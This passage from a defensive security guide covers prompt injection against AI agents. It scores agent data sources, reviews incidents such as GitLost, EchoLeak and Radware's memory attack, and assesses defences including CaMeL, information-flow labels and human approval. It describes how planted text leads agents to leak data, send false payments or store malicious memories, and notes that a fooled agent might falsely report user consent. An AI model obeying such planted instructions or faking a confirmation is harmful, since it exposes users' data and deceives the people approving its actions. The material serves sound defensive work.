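| Points | A: who can write | D: private data in reach | X: where data can go | T: damage the tools can do |
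|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the agent's user | None | Nowhere | None |
| 1 | Staff and contractors with a login | Routine internal information | To staff | Easy to undo, such as a wrong label |
| 2 | Outsiders the company has chosen | Confidential records | To chosen outsiders | Serious unless a person notices, such as a false payment request |
| 3 | Anyone | Keys, passwords or private code | To anyone | Severe, such as running commands |

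The score for a row is A × max(T, min(D, X)). Theft requires both data and a way out, so its score is the lower of D and X. Other damage, such as a false payment, needs no way out, so its score is T. The formula multiplies the higher of these two scores by A, because neither danger matters if no attacker can write to the source. It is based on the conditions in Willison's lethal trifecta, with T added to cover attacks that steal nothing.

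For the invoice assistant, D is 2, X is 3 and T is 2, so the part in brackets comes to 2. For the issue labeller, D is 0, X is 3 and T is 1, so it comes to 1. For the coding assistant, all the values are 3.

| Agent | Source | Who can write to it | How the author is verified | Text | A | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Error reports in Sentry | Anyone who copies the key from the website | Not at all | Raw | 3 | 9 |
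| Coding assistant | Public issues and pull requests | Any GitHub user | GitHub account | Raw | 3 | 9 |
| Invoice assistant | Messages, with quoted replies | Anyone with the address | Check of the sender's domain | Raw | 3 | 6 |
| Invoice assistant | Attachments | Anyone with the address | Check of the sender's domain | Extracted from the file | 3 | 6 |
| Invoice assistant | Its own notes on suppliers | In effect, anyone who has written to it | Not at all | Raw | 3 | 6 |
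| Coding assistant | Packages and their documentation | Each package's maintainers | Registry account | Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Coding assistant | The company's private code | Staff and two contractors | Company login, review by a colleague | Raw | 1 | 3 |
| Issue labeller | New issues | Any GitHub user | GitHub account | Raw | 3 | 3 |

### Which rows to change first

Brackwater should start with the error reports. They share the highest score with public issues but are much easier to handle. Developers can read the reports themselves and describe the fault to the assistant, so the company can disconnect Sentry from the assistant with little loss and remove that row from the list. Public issues are harder because the company wants the assistant to help fix the bugs that strangers report. The company will have to limit what the assistant can access while reading them.

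The invoice assistant comes next, and it may need more than one restriction. If Brackwater lets it send mail only to staff, X falls from 3 to 1, but the score stays at 6 because a stranger's email could still lead the assistant to prepare a false payment. If the company also removes the payment tool, T falls to 1 and all three of the assistant's rows drop to 3.

The issue labeller is at the bottom because it can do so little, even though anyone can write to it and start it. If a maintainer gives it a shell to reproduce bugs, it can read the credentials on the machine and run commands there. Its score then goes from 3 to 9, even though the agent, the source and the people who can write to it are the same.

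The points are rough judgements, and a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3. Some evidence suggests that such scores are better for ranking than for measuring. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, scored 13 open-source agents by two methods. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order), but the boundaries between levels such as "medium" and "high" still needed human judgement. A company with several rows at the top can choose between them by convenience, as Brackwater did.

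### Would it have helped in past cases?

GitLost is the easiest case. Its row would have shown an agent that answers issues from any GitHub user, can read private repositories and replies in public, a combination that scores 9. Anyone reading the row could have seen that the agent had too much access without knowing how to phrase the attack.

Cline's row would have scored 9 for shell access alone, even if the person filling it in had missed the shared cache.

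This scoring method underrates the attack on Azure DevOps. The attacker needed access to one of the company's projects, so A would have been 1 and the score only 3, yet the attack produced a false approval and leaked a confidential page. A company with many contractors might count anyone outside the team as an outsider, which would double the score but also move many harmless rows up the list.

EchoLeak shows that customers can't always find out how data could leave an assistant. A customer could have recorded that Copilot read strangers' mail along with confidential files, but could hardly have known that a Teams service would carry data out. The correct entry under exfiltration channels would have been "unknown", which counts as 3. With 2 points for confidential records, the row would have scored 6, the same as Brackwater's invoice assistant. Any vendor-run assistant that reads strangers'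 mail alongside confidential records will score at least 6 while its exfiltration channels are unknown. In such cases, the inventory can help a company decide whether to connect the assistant and to which mailboxes, but not how to repair it.

It is also much easier to fill in the right answers after an attack has become public. Nobody has shown that teams using an inventory like this one suffer fewer attacks.

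### What official guidance asks organisations to record

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, makes its most detailed recommendations in guidance it wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and four other agencies. The agencies recommend that organisations keep a trusted registry of agents, regularly compare it with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. They also recommend keeping a separate registry of third-party components and logging what information each agent retrieved.

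The guidance also recommends that agents consider how far they can trust each data source. An agent can hardly do that unless someone has worked out who writes to the source. However, the guidance doesn't recommend that organisations list their agents' outside sources or record who can write to them.

The UK's NCSC is one of the six agencies. In its own post on prompt injection, David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He does not ask for an inventory, but he passes on a principle from a public discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. To apply this principle, an organisation needs to know who that party is, and the field for authors records this.

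The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes close to recommending such a list in one place, where it calls for inventories that include agents, data, integrations and permissions. But this appears in the column about using AI for cyber defence. In the same row, under securing AI systems, the profile says that standard practices apply and that AI features inside purchased products can be hard to identify.

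The draft gives high priority to recording where data comes from, mainly training data. Feedback summarised by NIST (2026) included proposals to go further by signing and monitoring the records for training data. Even a complete set of these records would leave out content that an agent reads while working, such as an email that arrived this morning. None of the draft's entries on managing assets covers who can write to the content an agent reads.

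Other NIST work under way might fill the gap. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced plans for sets of security controls that would cover single agents and groups of agents.

OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes ranked lists of security risks, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. The other bodies mostly use its work as a reference. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends it for working out how someone might attack an agent, and NIST's draft cites OWASP's entry on supply-chain risk next to the rows on inventories. A list of risks can help a company judge the rows of its inventory, but the company still has to find out what its agents read.

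### Formats that researchers have proposed

Software companies already keep bills of materials, which list the components inside a program. Chu proposes an equivalent for agents that would also list the model, the standing instructions, and the connected MCP servers and their permissions. The proposal is still a concept, with no tool and no ratified standard.

Dutta and Moharir's AgentRiskBOM is closer to a working format. It is a structured file that describes what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate, along with its approval rules and logs. It has fields for the documents an agent searches and for labels on how far to trust them. A label such as "untrusted" is useful, but it doesn't show whether the content comes from a supplier or from anyone on the internet, so a company using the format would benefit from adding the author field.

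In their evaluation, the format exposed all of the risk categories that applied to the 13 agents, compared with 10.5% for an ordinary software bill of materials. This is unsurprising because the same researchers designed the format and chose the categories. In a more useful test, they made 33 changes to the agents' files, such as adding a tool, widening a permission or removing an approval step, and their software identified the type of every one. An organisation could run a similar comparison automatically whenever somebody edits an agent's settings, but it would miss any change not recorded in the file, such as a tool that someone connected without listing it.

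### Agents that nobody approved

Even an accurate inventory can omit a company's most dangerous agent, which may have been deployed without approval. Security Boulevard's *Meta's AI Safety Chief Couldn't Stop Her Own Agent* (2026) cites a survey by Gravitee, a software vendor, in which only 14.4% of organisations deployed agents with full security approval. More than half of deployed agents ran without security oversight or logging, while 82% of executives were confident their policies were adequate. Vendors' surveys tend to report large problems, so the exact figures are somewhat doubtful, but unapproved agents are clearly not rare.

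An organisation can acquire agents without choosing to. NIST's draft points out that vendors increasingly build AI into systems that organisations already have, which makes inventories hard to keep up to date. For example, a help-desk product that gains an assistant in a routine update can start reading customers' tickets the same day.

The account permissions described above are the best place to look for the rest. Expense claims for AI subscriptions and browser extensions on company laptops can also help. NIST's draft also suggests sorting network traffic into four groups (people, ordinary automated jobs, AI tools and outside parties), which could reveal an unlisted agent. None of these methods will detect an employee copying a customer's email into a personal chatbot at home.

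The Australian Cyber Security Centre's advice to deny access to unregistered agents is stronger, because an agent that can't reach the mailbox can't do harm there. But this works only where the company controls access. If registration takes two months, people will look for ways around it. A short form and a quick answer will probably bring more agents into the inventory than a threat of discipline, at least at first.

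### Upkeep and cost

An agent's access tends to grow after the first review. In one of the Australian Cyber Security Centre's scenarios, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to finances, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at first deployment. Other agents come to rely on its output, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool gains all of the purchasing agent's access.

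It makes sense to check a row whenever someone adds a tool, widens a permission, connects a source or changes what starts the agent, because a fixed yearly review would catch these changes late. It also makes sense to check the highest-scoring rows every few months regardless. For agents on GitHub, if the owner must approve any change to a workflow file, that approval is a good time to check the row. Vendors can change their products without such an approval, so the rows for those products depend more on scheduled checks.

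The inventory needs protection because it shows an attacker which agents to write to and what each could disclose. It shouldn't be in a public repository or in any folder that the listed agents can search.

The work grows with the number of agent-source pairs, since each pair takes one row. Brackwater has eight rows, which somebody could fill in within a day or two. A company with 50 agents and six sources for each would have 300 rows, or 100 hours of work at 20 minutes a row. The first attempt will take longer wherever nobody knows the answers. Experience with software bills of materials suggests that companies will need more than enthusiasm to complete the list. Dutta and Moharir cite a study in which practitioners valued the transparency those bills provide but still had trouble with tools, trust and adoption.

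Companies can save much of this effort. If 200 developers use a coding assistant with the same centrally managed settings, one set of rows covers them all. Companies can start with the sources that outsiders can write to and leave those that only staff can write to for later. If nobody uses a connection, removing it takes less time than finishing its row.

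## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads outside text

An organisation can disconnect some of the sources in its inventory, but a mail assistant still has to read mail, and an issue labeller still has to read issues. Their owners should assume that a planted instruction will eventually work, and limit what it can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set the strict goal that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this goal with current models, though an agent that does less has a better chance.

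### Before the agent reads

Deleting hidden text takes little effort. GitHub deletes it from issues and pull request comments before they reach Copilot cloud agent, its agent for writing pull requests. In Nakibly and Babo's replay, deleting the hidden text stopped every attack that had worked. This doesn't stop attacks that put instructions in plain view, such as in an issue title.

Deleting all hidden text also disrupts some projects that use hidden notes to coordinate their own agents. One agent can't see that another has claimed an issue, so both do the work. An agent filling in a template no longer sees the note telling it to leave a section for a person. The project can't easily keep its own notes and delete the rest, because GitHub copies a template's notes into each contributor's post, and anyone can imitate a claim. The project could instead coordinate its agents through labels, which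 GitHub normally lets only trusted people change, and then delete all hidden text.

A project can also filter by author. Only people with write access can start Copilot cloud agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. An outsider's issue can still reach the agent if a maintainer assigns it to the agent. In the GitInject tests, refusing outside authors stopped every attack, but outsiders then got no automated reviews. Similarly, an email assistant can be allowed to read only messages from known senders. This fails if a known sender's account has been hacked or a colleague forwards a stranger's message, and it doesn't work for a public contact address.

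A detector is a program, often another language model, that tries to recognise planted instructions and block them. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out, the attacker then has to deceive both the detector and the agent, which makes an attack harder but does not guarantee that it will fail. Detectors also block harmless text. In a test reported in *AutoDojo* (2026), fixed attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without a detector called PIGuard and never with it. Attacks generated to get past the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. With the detector, the share of harmless tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. The added protection does not justify that loss for a model that already resisted most of the fixed attacks.

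### CaMeL and a plan made before reading

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an agent into two models, one that can act but never sees outside text, and one that reads outside text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind built on this idea in 2025 with CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with a task much like this one. A user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in recent messages and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm.

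1. The planning model writes a short program. It sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no messages. The program fetches the messages, gets Bob's address from them, and sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the messages and labels them with where they came from and who may read them.
3. The reading model looks through the messages and returns an address. The software stores the address without showing it to the planning model, and labels it as coming from outside text.
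4. Before sending anything, the software applies the organisation's rule for the mail tool. If the rule requires a trusted recipient, the software refuses, because the address came from a message.

If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the reading model may try to follow it, but the model has no tool for forwarding mail and the program has no step that does so. The model can still return the stranger's address instead of Bob's, which is why the fourth step is necessary.

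The same rule also blocks the legitimate version of this task, because Bob's real address came from a message too. If the user types the address, the agent sends the email. An organisation could loosen the rule, but then a stranger could sometimes choose the recipient.

Other requests don't fit this design. If a user tells the assistant to do whatever Ana asks in her latest email, the planning model can't write the program without knowing what she wants.

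### How well CaMeL works and what it costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, using teams of agents in which one assigns work to the others. CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The benefit was largest for older models, such as GPT-4.1, where the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that the attacks came from a benchmark and that stronger, adaptive ones might have succeeded.

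On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's results before it has seen any, so somebody must first document what each tool returns. These losses come from separating the two models, because the researchers had switched off the rules about data, which would probably block more tasks.

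Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on 97 tasks without attacks, with its security rules on and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It completed 49. In another 22, the program ran but didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. Security rules blocked most of the remaining 26. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give an earlier figure of 67% on the same benchmark. They also note that using two models roughly doubles the number of model calls, so a user who wants ten emails processed may notice a delay.

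The rules about data matter because an attacker can plant false information instead of an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 25.0% of the time when CaMeL only separated the two models, because the reading model still returned wrong values and the program used them. CaMeL's strictest setting stopped all of these attacks. It tracks both the data that the program copies and cases where outside data decides which step runs next. Every other defence in the test let through at least 22.2% of the attacks.

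### Successors to CaMeL

In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, all the attacks that got past CaMeL crossed from one agent to another. In their demonstration, a user asked a team of agents, all running CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The first agent handled the summary safely as data, but then included it in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request, including the planted instruction, as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

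The researchers' own version, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. No attack in the benchmark succeeded against it, but it reduced usefulness by a further 3.2 points on average. A company that protects each of its agents should therefore also check how the agents pass work to one another.

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before any of it runs. It can enforce rules about order, for example that an agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Checking early also avoids starting a long task that a rule would block at the last step. CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 CaMeL rules the researchers examined. The other six depended on facts that are known only while the program is running, such as who has access to a shared file.

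Both teams worked with benchmarks and staged workflows, so their results don't show how often CaMeL would interfere with legitimate tasks in a real mailbox.

### Labels that decide where data may go

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, an older idea in computer security. Software labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as a program uses the data, and checks them before any data leaves the system.

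*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies this to an agent's messages, tool calls and stored data. A simple label records whether the data is trusted and the set R of people who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it (R₁ ∩ R₂). For example, if you and Ana may read an email, and you and the personnel department may read a salary file, then only you may read a summary of the two.

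*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) recommends two rules for using these labels. An agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. It may send data out if the same condition holds or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to email the budget to an auditor who isn't on the budget's list of readers. If the agent has read only the user's request, the software allows the email because the user is entitled to make that decision. If the agent has also read a stranger's message, the software blocks it because the stranger may have influenced the request. The agent can still send the budget to anyone on the list.

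An ordinary agent quickly runs into these limits because nobody can tell exactly which parts of a model's input influenced its output. Everything the model writes after reading one untrusted email must therefore be treated as untrusted too. Keeping outside text away from the planning model, as CaMeL does, avoids much of this problem. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also describes substantial delays from the checks in existing systems, and says researchers still need sound rules for when software may relax a label.

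The labels also have to be correct. A team that had marked Sentry's error reports as trusted because only staff can read them would have had no protection from fake reports. The author field in a content inventory is therefore a good place to start when assigning labels.

In November 2026, *Flowsh* (2026) extended the approach to the shell, the tool that coding agents use to run commands.

### Building a narrower agent

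A company can use the idea behind CaMeL without adopting the whole system. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that do this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Very little through outside content |
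| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
| Dual model | One model plans and acts, and another reads without tools | Change the values that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the values that the program uses |
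| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request once it has served its purpose | Little through the request itself; this design is for hostile or careless users |

In one example, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to the boss. If the assistant fixes its plan before reading the calendar, a malicious entry can't add a second recipient, but it can change what the boss reads. In another, an assistant collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. If a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice, the worst outcome is that a malicious file is included in the email.

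An issue labeller fits this approach well. A model with no tools reads the issue and returns one label from a fixed list. A short script checks that the label is on the list and applies it. A stranger who writes a hostile issue can then get the wrong label, and that's all. (This still matters if another job treats a label such as "approved" as permission to do something, so the list shouldn't include labels like that.)

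Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simpler test that needs no special software. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

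The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes any change the agent can make, so it also covers attacks that don't steal data. Meta suggests three ways for a mail assistant to comply: it can read mail only from trustworthy senders, work without access to any real private data, or send new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The second option is hardly possible for an assistant that reads somebody's inbox.

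An agent can also switch between these set-ups. It might research a question on the open web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The switch has to be one-way, since the agent may have picked up an instruction on the web.

Meta says the rule isn't enough on its own and doesn't cover milder harms, such as a misleading answer. The rule is most useful when a team is deciding whether to connect something to an agent, and most people can apply it in a few minutes.

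### Credentials, tools and ways out

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without settling which actions the agent is authorised to take there. A credential that allows fewer actions leaves less room for unauthorised ones. The script that applies labels needs permission to edit issues in one repository but not to change code, and the model doesn't need the token at all. A job that outsiders can start should have no other secrets, and the Cline incident shows why it shouldn't share a cache with a job that has them.

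GitHub lets Copilot cloud agent write to only one branch, a separate line of work within the repository. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and the person who asked for a pull request can't approve it either. By default, automated jobs don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access allows them. These limits protect the project's code well but do less to stop leaks, since anyone can read a pull request on a public repository.

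Blocking the routes by which data can leave is harder, because an agent often needs some of them to do its work. Meta suggests that a travel-booking assistant open only web addresses that come from trusted sources, never ones it built itself. OpenAI restricted ChatGPT in a similar way, but Radware still got data out with its ZombieAgent attack. If a mail assistant doesn't need the web, removing its web access is safer than writing a rule to limit it.

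Users can make attacks less likely to succeed by giving specific instructions. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tasks, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action to the agent, and 13.9% of the time when the request fully specified the action.

### Proton Bridge MCP

Proton Bridge MCP is a server that connects an AI agent to a Proton mail account. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes each of the server's defences. Considus makes the server, so the paper is a description of how it should work and not an independent test, but the company openly states which parts are weak.

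Considus lets the user choose one of three settings. In the first, the agent can only read. In the second, it can also file, label and draft messages, but it doesn't get the five tools that send mail. In the third, it gets every tool. Considus removes the sending tools because a model that can see a tool may be persuaded to use it, even if it has been told not to.

If the agent can send mail, the server checks where the recipient's address came from. The agent may write only to addresses that have appeared in the sender or recipient fields of a message, not to those found only in the text or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the agent can't reach. This is a simple version of CaMeL's fourth step. It stops attacks in which an email tells the assistant to forward invoices to some other address, even if the model tries to comply.

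The rule still lets the agent reply to anyone who has written, including strangers, and it doesn't restrict what the reply contains. Someone with confidential mail would be safer with the second setting, or with a short list of permitted recipients.

The server labels text from attachments as untrusted, which Considus compares to a "no junk mail" sticker. Before sending an email, the agent is supposed to show the user the recipient, subject and text, and then report that the user has agreed. But an agent that has been fooled could report this without asking the user. Considus calls the confirmation step a speed bump. A confirmation that the mail program itself displayed and recorded would be much stronger.

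### What human approval can stop

Approval works when the person can see that something is wrong. A finance manager who sees a message about to go to an unknown address with 40 invoices attached will probably stop it, however cleverly the attacker worded the instruction. The manager also has information that the software lacks, such as that the company has never dealt with the recipient.

Human approval becomes a weaker safeguard the more often people are asked for it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues caution that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Meta cautions that users may confirm a warning without reading it. If a manager gets 40 requests a day and one in a thousand is malicious, a malicious request arrives about every five weeks, and it is hard to stay suspicious through the roughly one thousand good ones that come before it.

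Tallam and Miller suggest matching approval requests to the risk of each action. An agent could look up calendar entries without asking, get a quick confirmation before moving a file to a shared folder, and need a stronger check before sending mail or money outside the company. People would then get fewer requests and be more likely to read them.

The other weakness is the information the person uses to decide. If the agent writes the summary, the attacker may have influenced it, as in GitInject's misleading reviews. The approval screen should therefore show the real recipient, the full text and the attachments, copied directly from the action the agent is about to take. It should also mark anything that came from outside. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that tracking data as CaMeL does could help here. For example, a manager who sees that the bank account number came from this morning's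 email has a good reason to phone the supplier and check it.

Some actions are hard to judge even with all of this. Few people can read a long command or a 2,000-line change and be confident that it is harmless. It is better to limit what such actions can affect.

### After an attack

The first step is to stop the agent, because the hostile message may still be in the inbox or issue tracker, and the next run would read it again. Somebody should save a copy of the message and then delete the original, since closing an issue leaves its text in place.

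Logs record what an agent did after it read outside text. GitHub keeps session logs for Copilot cloud agent and links each of the agent's commits to the log of the session that produced it, so a maintainer who finds a bad change can trace it to its session. The changes also carry the name of the person who asked for them. With other products, the vendor may have the only record, in which case the company using the agent has to ask for it before the vendor deletes it.

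Next, the company should replace every credential the agent could have reached, even if the logs have no record of the agent reading it. The company can find these credentials in the inventory's field for credentials and tools. It should then check that each old credential has stopped working, a step Cline missed. If the agent could write to a cache or an instruction file, the company should restore a version from before the attack.

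An agent's stored memory is easy to overlook when cleaning up after an attack. Radware's researchers got ChatGPT to save instructions that made it leak data in later conversations, and changing a password would not have removed them. If the agent's notes aren't labeled with their source, the safe choice is to delete everything it has saved since the hostile message arrived. This can erase months of useful notes if the attack went unnoticed for that long. A system that labels its stored data by source could delete only the notes that came from outside text.

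Finally, the same message may have gone to other people. A search of the company's mailboxes will show who else received it, and anyone who got mail from the hijacked agent needs a warning.

### Finding the same flaw in other agents

A company that writes its own agents can also check their code for similar flaws. In July 2026, GitHub added a check for system prompt injection to CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws. The check covers JavaScript and TypeScript programs. Outside text shouldn't get into the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to a model.

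On 28 October, GitHub released a public preview of a broader feature, AI applications scanning, which examines pull requests for risks such as indirect prompt injection in AI applications and agents. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, this feature has its own switch, so turning on GitHub's general AI scan, which looks for other kinds of flaw, doesn't automatically turn it on. The general scan doesn't load instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, which closes one of the routes in the GitInject tests, but it also doesn't run on pull requests from forks, where most outsiders' changes come from.

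Scanning code can find places where a programmer mistakenly let outside text reach a powerful tool. But every mail agent passes outside text to a model on purpose, so the team still has to decide what the model may do with it. A company that buys its assistant from a vendor has no code to scan.

### Controls for two common agents

The table shows how these controls apply to a mail assistant that drafts replies for one employee and to an agent that labels new issues on a public repository.

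| Step | Mail assistant | Issue-labelling agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | Remove hidden text | Remove hidden text, after moving the project's own notes to labels | Instructions in plain view |
| While reading | Plan from the user's request; a second model without tools reads the mail | The model returns one label from a fixed list | A false summary or a wrong label |
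| Tools | Drafts only, or a short list of recipients; no web access | No shell and no web access | The user sends a misleading draft |
| Credentials | One mailbox; no payment system | A script holds the token, which can edit issues only; no other secrets and no shared cache | Someone widens the access later |
| Approval | A person sees the real recipient, text and attachments before mail leaves the company | Not needed, unless a label starts another job | A tired or misled approver |
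| After an attack | Stop the assistant, delete the message, replace credentials, clear its notes, warn recipients | Stop the job, delete the issue's text, replace the token and the model key, correct the labels | Data that has already left |
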